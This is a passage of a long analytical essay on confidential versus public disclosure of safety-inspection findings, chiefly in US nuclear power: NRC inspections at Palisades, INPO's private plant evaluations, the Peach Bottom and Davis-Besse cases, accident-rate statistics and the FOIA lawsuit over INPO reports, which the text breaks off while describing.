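# Confidential and public disclosure of safety-inspection findings in industries that risk catastrophe

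## What the dispute is about and why accident records cannot settle it

Nuclear plants, airlines, banks, high-containment laboratories and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence all face some form of safety inspection. Inspectors look for weaknesses that could lead to disaster and record what they find. A legislature or regulator usually decides who may read the findings, though sometimes the firm itself does. Some people favor confidentiality because they believe staff and managers admit faults only when outsiders will not hear of them. Others want the findings published, arguing that firms fix faults only when outsiders can see them. A third group would let a public watchdog read findings that are withheld from the public.

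An inspection finding is a weakness, a violation or a rating that an examiner has recorded. Regulators use the term more narrowly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American power reactors, and under its *Inspection Manual Chapter 0612 Issue Screening* (2026) a finding is a performance deficiency that is more than minor. A performance deficiency is a failure to meet a legal requirement or a standard the operator set for itself, when the operator could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. The NRC then grades the finding by colour, with Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. A violation is a breach of a binding rule, so an operator that falls short only of its own standard can receive a finding without having broken the law. Operators must correct minor violations, but inspection reports do not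 routinely include them, so even a very open inspection system publishes only a selection of the problems it identifies.

The manual also sorts findings by how the fault was discovered. Plant staff or NRC inspectors may have found it, or it may have become obvious through an alarm, an unplanned shutdown or a visible leak. A fault that only the staff know about stays hidden unless they report it, and much of the dispute is about what makes them do so.

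### Three documents that people confuse

Arguments about secrecy often go wrong because the two sides have different documents in mind. An outsider writes a routine inspection report after a visit that takes place whether or not anything has happened. An incident or near-miss report comes from inside the organization, usually from the person who made the mistake or was nearby. A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could have. An accident investigation follows harm that is already public knowledge, and the investigators have wreckage, instrument records and often the legal power to make people answer questions.

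The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan shows how closely inspection reports and incident reports depend on each other. Palisades closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec International, is trying to restart it. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a routine inspection report dated 31 August, describes work in a pit for handling fuel. On two days in February, air samples from the floor above the pit showed radioactivity at about seven and thirteen times the level at which the plant's procedure required work to stop. Workers on that floor wore no respirators. Under the procedure, staff had to evacuate the area, notify the radiation protection supervisors and enter the event in the plant's corrective action programme as a "condition report". Staff did not evacuate the area or make the entry. The three inspectors learned of the readings by talking to staff and watching the work, then asking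 for the sample records. They rated the finding Green because no worker had exceeded a dose limit.

An insider who says nothing about a near miss is usually not found out, so fear of publicity can harm incident reporting the most. It can also do some harm to routine inspections, since inspectors rely on what staff tell them, and it probably harms accident investigations the least. The success of a confidential scheme for incident reports is therefore weak evidence for keeping inspection reports secret, and the openness of accident investigations is equally weak evidence for publishing near misses.

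### Who might read a finding

Inspection findings can go to a narrow or a wide audience. The narrowest is the inspected firm, which has to do the repairs. Its industry peers may run the same equipment and want the warning, and American nuclear operators have their own institute for sharing such warnings. Insurers want to price the risk. The regulator can order repairs, levy fines or close the plant. The next reader is a watchdog outside the regulator, perhaps a legislature's auditor or an independent panel with a duty of confidence. The widest audience is the public, which includes reporters, customers, competitors, plaintiffs' lawyers and anyone planning an attack.

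Most real systems fall somewhere between full confidentiality and full public disclosure. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared thirteen American audit and inspection schemes, from organic labelling to nursing homes, to draw lessons for audits of algorithms. Only four require the contents of audits to be made public in some form. All the schemes that use third-party auditors give them access to information that outsiders cannot get.

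A system can also vary what it releases and when. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened American financial auditing after the Enron fraud, the oversight board for auditors publishes the deficiencies it finds in an audit firm only if the firm fails to fix them within twelve months. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, releases a summary of a device's safety and efficacy after its decision, without the confidential material. Raji and colleagues call such arrangements "restricted transparency" and favour a version for AI in which a register of all audit results is open in summary form to everyone or to vetted applicants.

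A single regulator may disclose more about some subjects than others. The NRC told Palisades that it would make the radiation report public, along with any reply from the company. But it withheld what its security inspections found in 2015. Its annual report to Congress on those inspections, as RadWaste Monitor described it, gave totals: 242 inspections, 22 of them with simulated armed attacks, and 138 findings, 136 of them in the lowest categories.

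### The candour argument

The candour argument rests on the fact that inspectors can see little for themselves. A valve that sticks twice a year will probably work on the day of the visit, so the inspector may learn of the fault only if the mechanic who knows about it chooses to mention it. Mentioning it carries risks, which grow with the number of people who can read the record. If the record can reach a court, a plaintiff can quote it to show that the firm knew about the fault. If it reaches the regulator's enforcement staff, a penalty may follow. A reporter can turn a technical remark into a headline, which a rival can show to customers.

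The mechanic, the manager and the lawyer who reviews the text all know this, and they can easily leave the item off the list, describe it in vaguer words or settle it by telephone. Inspectors may also soften their language once they expect to see it in a newspaper. The record then contains fewer faults and poorer descriptions of those that remain, and the people who could have made the repair never hear of the problem. The loss is hard to measure because there is no record of what went unreported.

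After another inspection at Palisades in 2026, the NRC concluded that two departments, quality assurance and supply chain, had a "chilled work environment", in which employees hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. This is a real case of silence, but it does not neatly fit the argument for confidentiality. The employees feared retaliation from inside the company, so keeping the inspectors' conclusions out of the newspapers would not have helped them.

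Secrecy about who spoke might help them. Holtec had 30 days to submit a plan. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026) reports that the plan relies on confidential interviews by an independent team. Site personnel are not allowed to control who is interviewed or sit in on the conversations. The conclusion about the two departments is therefore public, while individual testimony stays private. The candour argument strongly supports hiding the speaker's identity. It supports hiding the finding less strongly, and only if we also assume that the firm itself, and not just its employees, will hold back information when findings are published.

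That premise is plausible. A regulator can remove details that identify a person or firm before it publishes a report, but this works badly when the firm is one of a kind. Palisades would be the first American plant to restart after entering decommissioning, so removing names would not disguise it. Firms also know that critics may describe published findings more harshly than the regulator does. In The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026), an engineer advising a group opposed to the restart said that more than half the people in the two departments felt they would be fired for raising concerns. The NRC's statement to the same newspaper was milder, saying that it had identified no violations or significant plant safety issues and was concerned about the work environment's effect on the two departments. A company lawyer could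 cite the difference between these statements as a reason to disclose less in future.

### The publicity argument

People who want findings published usually begin with the firm's financial incentives. A repair costs the firm money now, in parts, labour and lost production, while the fault will probably cause no harm this year or next. As long as no outsider knows about the fault, the firm loses little by waiting. Publication can put immediate pressure on the firm, because customers may leave, investors may sell, neighbours may oppose a licence and voters may press their representatives. That pressure gives managers a reason to order the repair now. Raji and colleagues mention the drug company SuperGen, whose shares plummeted after the FDA revealed that the company had overstated the safety and efficacy of a cancer drug.

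Publication also lets outsiders check the regulator by comparing what its inspectors found with what it did about it. When findings are confidential, an agency that fails to act on a fault, because it lacks staff or has grown too friendly with the firm, seldom has to explain why. Private auditors need the same check. One study that Raji and colleagues cite examined the monitoring methods of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and found that its audits had missed several major violations. Because the audits were confidential, researchers and campaign groups could not verify them.

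These two arguments depend on different readers. Market and political pressure requires many readers, or at least readers with money or votes, while checking the regulator requires only one who is competent, independent and able to make trouble for it. Giving a watchdog access to the findings can therefore provide a full check on the regulator but only a little market and political pressure. Anyone who thinks that firms respond mainly to customers and investors will find it a poor substitute for public disclosure.

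The radiation findings at Palisades show how hard it is to tell whether publicity leads a company to fix safety problems. The inspection ended on 20 March 2026 and the report came out on 31 August. Four days later, Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026) included a statement from the company that it had completed a root-cause evaluation and strengthened its controls, procedures, oversight and staffing. At least part of the repair came before the publicity, because the inspection report already listed corrective actions, including a new review process for high-risk radiological work. A single case cannot show whether the company acted because the regulator was watching or because it knew that the report would eventually be public.

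### Attackers and panics

Two further reasons for secrecy would hold even if employees reported every fault. A description of a weak fence or a gap in the guards' routine helps intruders, which is why the NRC treats the details of its security findings as sensitive. Publication can also cause the disaster that inspectors hoped to prevent, as when depositors learn that a bank is weak and all withdraw their money at once.

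Both reasons support delay and redaction (removing passages before others may read a report), but not blanket secrecy. An attacker benefits from knowing the nature and location of a weakness that is still open. He learns little from an annual total, and not much from a weakness that the firm has since fixed, unless other sites have the same one. A panic requires a named firm and people who can pull out of it, and the danger passes once the firm has recovered or shut. The two reasons weigh against sharing findings with a watchdog only to the extent that it might leak them.

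### Recorded times fixed

The candour argument is about how many faults reach the record, and the publicity argument is about how many of the recorded faults the firm then repairs. A fault has to pass both stages before anyone is safer, so the safety gain is a product:

safety gain = share of faults recorded × share of recorded faults fixed

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the pieces fit.

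| Who may read the findings | Share recorded | Share of those fixed | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and regulator only (confidential) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Everyone (public) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Firm, regulator and watchdog | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 |

With these figures, publication does slightly better than confidentiality, even though three in every eight faults that would otherwise be recorded go unrecorded. If people were somewhat more fearful and the recording rate under publication fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the gain from publication would fall to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and confidentiality would do better.

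The point where the ranking flips follows from setting the two products equal. Write *r* for the share recorded and *f* for the share fixed, with subscripts *p* for public and *c* for confidential. Publication is better when

*r*ₚ × *f*ₚ > *r*꜀ × *f*꜀, or equivalently *r*ₚ / *r*꜀ > *f*꜀ / *f*ₚ.

Publication improves safety as long as the proportion of the record that survives it is larger than the ratio of the old repair rate to the new one. Here that ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or five ninths, so public recording must stay above 0.8 × 5/9, which is about 0.44. Someone who is sure that publicity frightens people, or that it speeds up repairs, still needs both ratios to show whether it makes them more or less safe.

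Watchdog access comes out best in the table because of the invented numbers used. At a recording rate of 0.75, it beats confidentiality only if the watchdog raises the repair rate above 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53. A compromise can also combine the drawbacks of both sides. If fear of the watchdog lowered the recording rate to 0.65 and the repair rate rose only to 0.6, the result would be 0.39, less than under either of the simpler arrangements.

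The product also treats all faults as equally serious, which may matter more than anything else in the example. Suppose that 10 faults in every 100 are grave, together carry half of the total risk, and are the ones people most want to hide. Under publication, staff still record 50 faults in 100, but only 2 of the 10 grave ones and 48 of the other 90. With a repair rate of 0.9 throughout, the share of risk removed is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (48/90) × 0.9 = 0.33, where the simple product gave 0.45. If staff are not especially reluctant to record grave faults confidentially, confidential recording still removes 0.40, which is now more than publication does. The bias could also run in the other direction, since public anger may concentrate repairs on the worst faults, and a count of findings would be the same in all these cases.

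### Why a clean record proves so little

The industries in this dispute face tail risk, a very small chance of a very large loss, so comparing how many accidents plants have under secrecy and under publicity is not a reliable way to judge the two policies. That comparison would be simpler than using the two shares, and it could work for ordinary risks, such as falls from ladders.

Nuclear reactors have the best-studied numbers. The NRC's policy statement on severe accidents defines them as accidents that substantially damage the reactor core, whether or not anyone outside the plant is seriously harmed. An NRC paper on its safety goals gives the subsidiary goal for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The United States had 94 operating reactors in March 2026, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's page *U.S. nuclear industry*,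 and a fleet of that size accumulates 940 reactor-years in a decade. If the true risk equals the goal, the expected number of severe accidents in the decade is 0.094, and the chance of having none is *e*^(−0.094), or about 91%.

Now suppose that a change in who reads the findings halves the risk, which would be a large effect for any safety reform. The expected number of severe accidents in a decade falls to 0.047, and the chance of a decade without one rises to about 95%. Because an accident-free decade is likely at either rate, it provides almost no evidence about which rate applies. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would, after such a decade, give the lower one a probability of about 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a statistician would need data covering a period long enough for about 18 severe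 accidents to be expected at the old rate. That is 180,000 reactor-years, or some 1,900 years of operation by the American fleet.

The improvement would still be worth having. If a severe accident cost $200 billion (an illustrative figure), halving the risk would save an expected $9.4 billion per decade. But nine decades in ten would be free of accidents even without the reform.

Even worldwide accident records give only a rough estimate of the risk. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) counted four core-melt accidents at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about 1 in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. They excluded military and experimental reactors and treated the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident. Rates of 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 10,000 both lie inside that interval,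 so the risk could fall to a quarter of its level without leaving it.

The accident record can reveal larger errors. An NRC study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which falls outside the interval, and Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) found the history of accidents sufficient to reject the industry's very low estimates. But Raju counted eight core-damage accidents in just over 15,000 reactor-years, twice as many as Rose and Sweeting counted in nearly the same span. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten in more than 19,000. Both counts give a rate of about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years. Deciding which events count as core-damage accidents therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two, as much as the imagined reform would.

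Smaller events are far more common, but using them to estimate the risk of large accidents assumes that both have the same causes. The counts also depend on how much is disclosed, which is the subject of the dispute. Member states must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about events at level 2 or above on its seven-level scale, but Rose and Sweeting note that the public can see those notices for only twelve months. Researchers have had to reconstruct the history from newspapers, journals and regulators' releases. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses such a reconstruction because no authoritative and comprehensive public record existed. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), another statistical study, cites the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, as saying that the severity of accidents is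 often underreported.

The results vary with the list used. Rose and Sweeting examined whether operators learn from experience. Using a list from *The Guardian*, which had 16 relevant events, they saw no sign of learning after the first 500 or so reactor-years. In Benjamin Sovacool's much longer list, the yearly chance of an incident or accident per reactor fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

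Rose and Sweeting's comparison of countries reveals an even bigger problem with judging secrecy by accident records. The number of known accidents rose in step with reactor-years everywhere except in the United States, which had 54 when the pattern elsewhere predicted about 15. They could not determine whether American reactors have more accidents or whether more of their accidents become known. By this measure, a rule that persuaded people to report more would make an industry look more dangerous, at least at first, and a rule that frightened them into silence would make it look safer. Settling the dispute requires evidence about what people write down when they know who will read it and what firms repair afterwards.

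## How American nuclear operators inspect one another in private

Two sets of inspectors examine every American power reactor. The NRC publishes most of what its inspectors find. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the operators' own body, sends its inspectors' reports to the plant's owner, an insurer and very few others. Both have inspected the same plants for more than forty years, which is about as close as any industry comes to a direct comparison of public and confidential findings. The effects of the two are hard to separate because every plant gets both. But enough INPO documents have become public to show what its inspectors write and some of what happened afterwards.

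### Why the operators set up their own inspectors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission investigated and concluded that meeting the regulations was not enough. It wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The operators founded the institute, known as INPO, in 1979.

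American nuclear operators agreed to inspect one another largely out of self-interest. After Three Mile Island, any operator could see that one badly run plant might turn the country against all of them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its own work, gives this shared risk as the reason members committed themselves to the institute. Every company that operates or builds a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO since the start.

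The members also run INPO. In 2007 its board consisted of twelve utility chief executives and two utility presidents. Dues cover most of the budget, now about $110 million a year according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), to which INPO contributed a long section. About a third of the technical staff are on loan from utilities. INPO's founders bet that operators would be strict with each other because they share the consequences of an accident, although in most industries an inspectorate funded and governed by the companies it inspects would be lenient.

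### From the team's arrival to the rating

An INPO team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant roughly every two years. It includes operators and engineers from other utilities, someone from the host utility, and a senior industry executive as adviser. The team watches people at work, interviews them, reads the plant's records, and runs control-room crews through simulator exercises. It examines operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and looks for problems that cut across departments, such as managers tolerating known faults.

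The timetable has varied. When INPO tested a new version at Prairie Island in Minnesota, the full team spent a week at the plant, then a week back in Atlanta reading and drafting. A smaller group returned in the third week to check the findings (Utilities Service Alliance, *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island*, 2019). Since 2014, INPO has also followed each plant's data between visits. Each monitor covers about six plants and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter.

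The visit ends with an exit meeting, where the team tells the utility what strengths and "areas for improvement" it found. The chief executive also hears some remarks there that never go into the report. INPO describes these remarks as subjective and often intuitive, meant to catch a decline before it appears in the figures. The utility then responds in writing to each area for improvement, listing the repairs it commits to. INPO prints the responses in the final report, and the next team checks them.

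The chief executive also gets a rating from 1, for an excellent plant, to 5, for one where the margin of safety is substantially reduced. As of 2007, no plant had received a 5 in over a decade. The rating grew out of INPO's annual workshop for chief executives. For the 1983 workshop, INPO prepared a set of indicators for each station, including a judgment of its overall performance. The board then approved making such a judgment after every evaluation and giving it to the chief executive in private. The workshop is still held each year, and by most accounts the executives learn there how all the plants compare. A poor rating is therefore known to other executives, whose own reactors depend on how that plant is run.

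The rating is not kept very secret inside the plants. In May 2021, an official of a New York electrical workers' union told members on the union's website that twenty evaluators had just spent two weeks at their plant and had listed five strengths and two areas for improvement. He added that the plant was currently rated 2 (Bradshaw 2021).

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities sponsor, covers damage to the plant and the cost of replacement power during a long shutdown. Its members have told INPO to let NEIL read their evaluations. Writers on INPO often say that a bad rating raises the premium, but INPO says only that NEIL looks for anything that could affect whether it can insure the member. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to cooperate, which would make insurance hard to get, though by 2007 it had never done so. GAO found that the insurers who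 cover liability, meaning harm to people outside the plant, did not receive the reports, so unlike NEIL they could not use INPO's findings to set premiums.

### What a finding looked like at Hatch

The NRC's online archive now holds a number of early evaluations. One package, which the NRC released after a Freedom of Information Act request, contains fourteen from 1981 to 1983. Not all the evaluations in the archive are readable. In INPO's *Evaluation of Sequoyah Nuclear Plant* (1981), page after page has the headings "Finding", "Recommendation" and "Response" with almost nothing underneath.

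The text of INPO's *Evaluation of Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant* (1981) survives. An INPO team spent two weeks at Hatch, a twin-reactor plant in Georgia, from 26 October 1981. The team concluded that qualified people were running the plant safely and that the equipment was in satisfactory condition. It also listed more than two dozen weaknesses, each with a recommendation and the company's reply.

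One finding was that a number of defects around the plant did not appear in the maintenance system, so the plant's own records gave a false picture of its condition. The inspectors who noticed this came from the same industry but from outside the plant, and the public had no access to the maintenance records. The company replied that it would start regular walk-round inspections, lower the threshold for writing up a fault and enter the missing items by February 1982.

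Another finding was that some supervisors did not enforce the radiation rules. One had let a worker ignore an alarm on a contamination monitor, and supervisors on the refuelling floor had not made workers wear their protective clothing properly. The supervisors had copies of the plant's own reports for the previous 18 months, which showed that operations staff often broke the rules. The company replied that it had sent out a memo restating its policy, dated 4 November, the day before the exit meeting, and suggested that the item "may be considered complete".

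INPO found all the replies satisfactory and asked for a written progress report in six months. It may well have checked on the supervisors at its next visit. But no outsider could ask whether a memo was enough, the way a reporter or local resident could have asked about the radiation finding at Palisades in 2026.

At least five of the replies claim that plant staff already knew about the problem. Companies have an obvious reason to write that, but if it is even partly true, the evaluation did more to raise the priority of known faults than to uncover new ones. That would increase the rate at which faults are repaired, whereas the usual argument for confidentiality concerns the rate at which they are recorded.

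### INPO's case for privacy

Besides the familiar candour argument, INPO officials gave GAO one about the standard itself.

NRC inspectors check whether a plant meets the rules, while INPO compares it with the best practice in the industry, so even a good plant gets a long list of findings, as Hatch did. The officials feared that a utility forced to defend such a list in public would start doing only what the law requires, and that standards across the industry would fall.

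Multiplying faults recorded by faults fixed doesn't account for changes in what counts as a fault. If publication led inspectors to lower their standards, plants could report fewer faults, fix every one and still be less safe.

If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires a utility to report to the NRC, INPO's own rules require it to make sure that someone reports it. The confidential material is mainly findings that the law doesn't require utilities to report, along with the rating and the team's opinion of the managers.

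Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the fullest defence of the system. It presents INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation and a major force behind safer plants, and calls the method "communitarian". The title refers to the operators' position after 1979. On this view, executives change their ways when told to by peers who understand the work and have their own reactors to worry about. INPO's formal procedure relies on the same pressure. If a plant does not respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board.

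### Peach Bottom

The best-known use of that pressure was at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 an INPO evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. Little seems to have improved by 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators slept on the job, played video games and had rubber-band fights.

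INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the Peach Bottom plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. INPO returned in October 1987 and criticised the company's top management. Three Mile Island Alert, citing a newsletter's report of the visit, says INPO found little sign that anyone at headquarters had been held accountable for conditions at the plant. The company's chairman and president left early in 1988, and INPO's admirers give its criticism much of the credit.

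These events support them only in part. INPO had correctly identified the plant's problems more than two years before the shutdown, which suggests that its evaluators were getting honest information. But the private warning did not get the problems fixed. By the time INPO's criticism had an effect, the NRC had closed the reactors, the company was paying for replacement power, and newspapers were covering the story. It is hard to say how much executives at other utilities added to that pressure.

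The public system had done no better beforehand. In June 1984 the NRC announced several alleged violations at Peach Bottom, including a failure to recognise that a control rod was moving too slowly, and proposed a fine of $30,000, a trivial sum for a utility of that size. Both the NRC, in public, and the industry's own inspectors, in private, had identified the plant as a problem in 1984, but operators were still sleeping on duty in 1987.

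### What the public did not hear

INPO's reports can also take the place of public ones. When the NRC learns of a fault that other plants may share, it can send them an information notice, which anyone may read. GAO found about twelve cases over two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so INPO's private warnings replaced roughly one in sixteen potential public notices.

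One of the missing notices concerned a type of relief valve that staff had set wrongly at three plants, an error that can make the valve leak and disable the safety system it is attached to. Another concerned the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where poor drainage caused an electrical fault. A maintenance crew misplaced a cable while investigating the fault, and the operators had to shut the reactor down. The operators of other plants heard about both problems from INPO, so safety probably did not suffer much. Much of the raw information was already public, because utilities must report such events to the NRC. But people outside the industry did not get the NRC's judgment that the same problems could occur at other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

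GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of inspection because INPO was doing similar evaluations. A team of experienced NRC inspectors, who examined how well management controlled a plant's work, had visited ten plants in 1981. The agency reduced this to between three and six a year. The NRC staff involved thought INPO's evaluations were more thorough. Even so, the cut replaced some inspections that could have led to public findings with confidential ones.

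In the early 1990s Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed nuclear power, accused the NRC of hiding the industry's self-criticism from view. The group had obtained 56 INPO reports and evaluations and compared them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants, written under its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance programme. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that in each of the eight areas evaluated, the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO raised.

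Public Citizen's comparison is the most direct evidence so far of what confidentiality hides, but it is easy to read too much into. An INPO finding may describe a plant that is mediocre but legal, in which case the NRC had no duty to mention it. The 56 documents were the ones the group could get, and they may not be typical. NRC staff had told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that the NRC's own inspectors, who could read the reports at the plant but not keep copies, already knew of any serious problem. The result fits that explanation if the missing issues were minor and Public Citizen's own explanation if they were serious, but a count of the issues doesn't show which they were.

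The NRC's and INPO's assessments were similar in form. NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1983) for Georgia Power, which owned Hatch, involved a meeting between NRC staff and the company's senior people and a written reply from the company, much as INPO's evaluation had. Utilities continued to cooperate with both.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the coolant. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole.

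INPO does not publish its evaluations, so outsiders cannot check how it had rated the plant or whether any team had warned about the lid. According to INPO, notable leaks of borated water occurred from the early 1980s onward. Some of them corroded parts that hold the reactor's pressure. INPO began specialist visits on steam generators in 1996, on the insides of boiling-water reactors in 2001, and on boric acid corrosion in 2003, the year after the hole was found.

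The NRC had given Davis-Besse good public ratings. In late 2001, after operators of other plants had found cracks in similar reactor lids, NRC staff prepared an order that would have shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year. The company objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February, although it had a specific reason to worry about the lid and the power to act.

Nobody had recorded the hole before March 2002, so no rule about who may read findings could have exposed it. But plant staff had written for years about the boric acid deposits on top of the lid, and had not cleaned them off completely. An outside engineer with access to those entries might have asked what lay underneath. This is an argument for having a competent person read the records, and it matters little whether that person is a member of the public, a better NRC inspector or part of a tougher INPO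 team.

A design weakness at the same plant had earlier gone uncorrected for years after the regulator identified it. According to GAO, the NRC recommended in 1979 that the company add a third auxiliary feedwater pump to correct the weakness, but gave it time to study alternatives. In the mid-1980s, before the company had installed the pump, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system.

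INPO's private network was most useful after the 2002 discovery at Davis-Besse. INPO sent every American plant a report on what had gone wrong there, including the management failures, with steps for each plant to take. Its evaluation teams then reviewed what each plant had done. A public report can include the same lesson, but the NRC has no equally easy way to make managers discuss it.

### Ratings and peer reviews that anyone can read

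Since 2000 the NRC has used its Reactor Oversight Process to place each reactor in one of five categories, based on the coloured inspection findings and measurements such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It inspects reactors in lower categories more. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reports that five reactors were in the second category for 2025, including Hope Creek in New Jersey and both units at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

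Most reactors are usually in the top category of the public rating, so it identifies plants with trouble but does little to distinguish good plants from average ones. INPO's number is meant to make that distinction, so the two scales would not be interchangeable even if INPO published its own.

The NRC's public system also makes some allowance for candour. An older edition of its manual lets the NRC leave certain old design faults out of a plant's rating if they do not reflect on how the operator works now. If an engineer finds a forty-year-old calculation error, the plant is then less likely to lose its place in the top category, although the finding can still be public.

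Publication does not guarantee a full record either. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, cites a 1993 report by the NRC's own inspector general in which inspectors said they were dissuaded from finding violations. In *NRC's Transparency*, Lochbaum (2015) reports that the agency withheld a public meeting's feedback form for four years as unfit for disclosure, although the form was blank.

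The IAEA's peer reviews are a closer comparison with INPO's. At a government's invitation, the agency sends experienced operators and engineers from other countries to review a plant against international safety standards. They write recommendations, and a later team checks what has been done about them. The agency releases the report after about three months unless the host state objects, and many states don't. Peer review can evidently work in some form even when its reports are published. But the host chooses to invite the team, everyone knows from the start that the text may become public, and the plant receives no overall mark. These differences may make the reports politer than INPO's, but it is hard to know without INPO's reports to compare them with.

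The basic American arrangement was still in place in 2026, with the NRC publishing its ratings and findings. In the NRC's national report of May 2026, INPO described its confidentiality rules much as it had in 2007. Members must not pass INPO's reports on and should keep them out of lawsuits. Export controls have led INPO to share less with operators abroad.

The NRC is under pressure to change. An executive order of 23 May 2025 told it to reform, and NEI, the industry's lobby, backed the order in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), which calls for faster approval of new reactors and of higher output from old ones. Foreign reviewers had already listed continuing changes to the Reactor Oversight Process among the agency's challenges in 2023. If the NRC cuts spending on inspections, the obvious precedent is the 1982 cut. INPO could take on some of the lost inspection work, but the public would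 not see its findings.

### Why the plants got better

American reactors run far better than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reports, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

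INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement, but its effect is hard to isolate because much else changed too. The NRC imposed new requirements after Three Mile Island and later began publishing ratings. Electricity markets opened to competition, which made each day of lost output more expensive. Some poor performers closed, which raised the average even if no surviving plant improved. Owners also replaced worn equipment, and INPO itself names new steam generators as one reason for better results.

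These measures also track reliability better than they track the risk of a severe accident. A plant that puts off an inspection will produce more electricity that year, and Davis-Besse was producing electricity in January 2002 with a hole in its reactor lid.

Even a firm estimate of INPO's contribution would not isolate the effect of confidentiality, because members also get a demanding standard, visitors who know the work, comparison with other plants and an insurer who reads the result. Any of these might work as well, or nearly as well, in public. All American operators belong to INPO, so there is no comparison group of plants that had the visits but published the reports. The IAEA's reviews might provide one if someone compared repairs at plants whose reports were published with repairs at plants whose governments objected to publication, though those governments are unlikely to be a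 random sample.

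## The lawsuit over the nuclear reports and the watchdog compromise

The NRC is allowed to read much of what INPO writes about American nuclear plants, but it has agreed not to publish it. In 1984 a campaign group asked for some of these documents and sued when the NRC refused. The case took eight years. It left this arrangement in place but changed the rules on which company documents the public can get from any federal agency.

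### The documents in dispute

The lawsuit concerned INPO's reports on safety events, not its evaluations of plants. INPO issued three kinds, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. A Significant Event Report described something that had gone wrong at a plant and discussed the likely causes. A Significant Operating Event Report went into more detail and made recommendations for other plants. An Operation and Maintenance Reminder covered a smaller fault and how the plant had corrected it. INPO's analysts wrote all of them using comments from working-level employees who knew about the problem.

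A warning is useful only if it reaches the people who run similar equipment, so INPO distributed these reports far more widely than its evaluations. It sent them to all its members, the insurer NEIL and a utilities' safety research centre. Equipment makers got the reports that mentioned their products. Under a 1982 agreement, INPO also sent copies to the NRC. All recipients agreed not to pass the reports on without INPO's consent.

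### Eight years in court

The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's organization Public Citizen, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The NRC refused under the Act's Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential".

The appeals court accepted that even a report on a leaking valve was commercial information, because news of safety problems could affect the utilities' commercial fortunes. People who favour publication rely on the same effect to make firms carry out repairs.

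The Act does not define "confidential". Since 1974 the court had used a test from *National Parks v. Morton*, a case about the accounts of companies that ran concessions in national parks. An agency could withhold a company's information if releasing it was likely to make such information harder for the government to get in future, or to substantially harm the company's competitive position. The NRC argued that release would make INPO's information harder to get, and in 1986 a trial court agreed.

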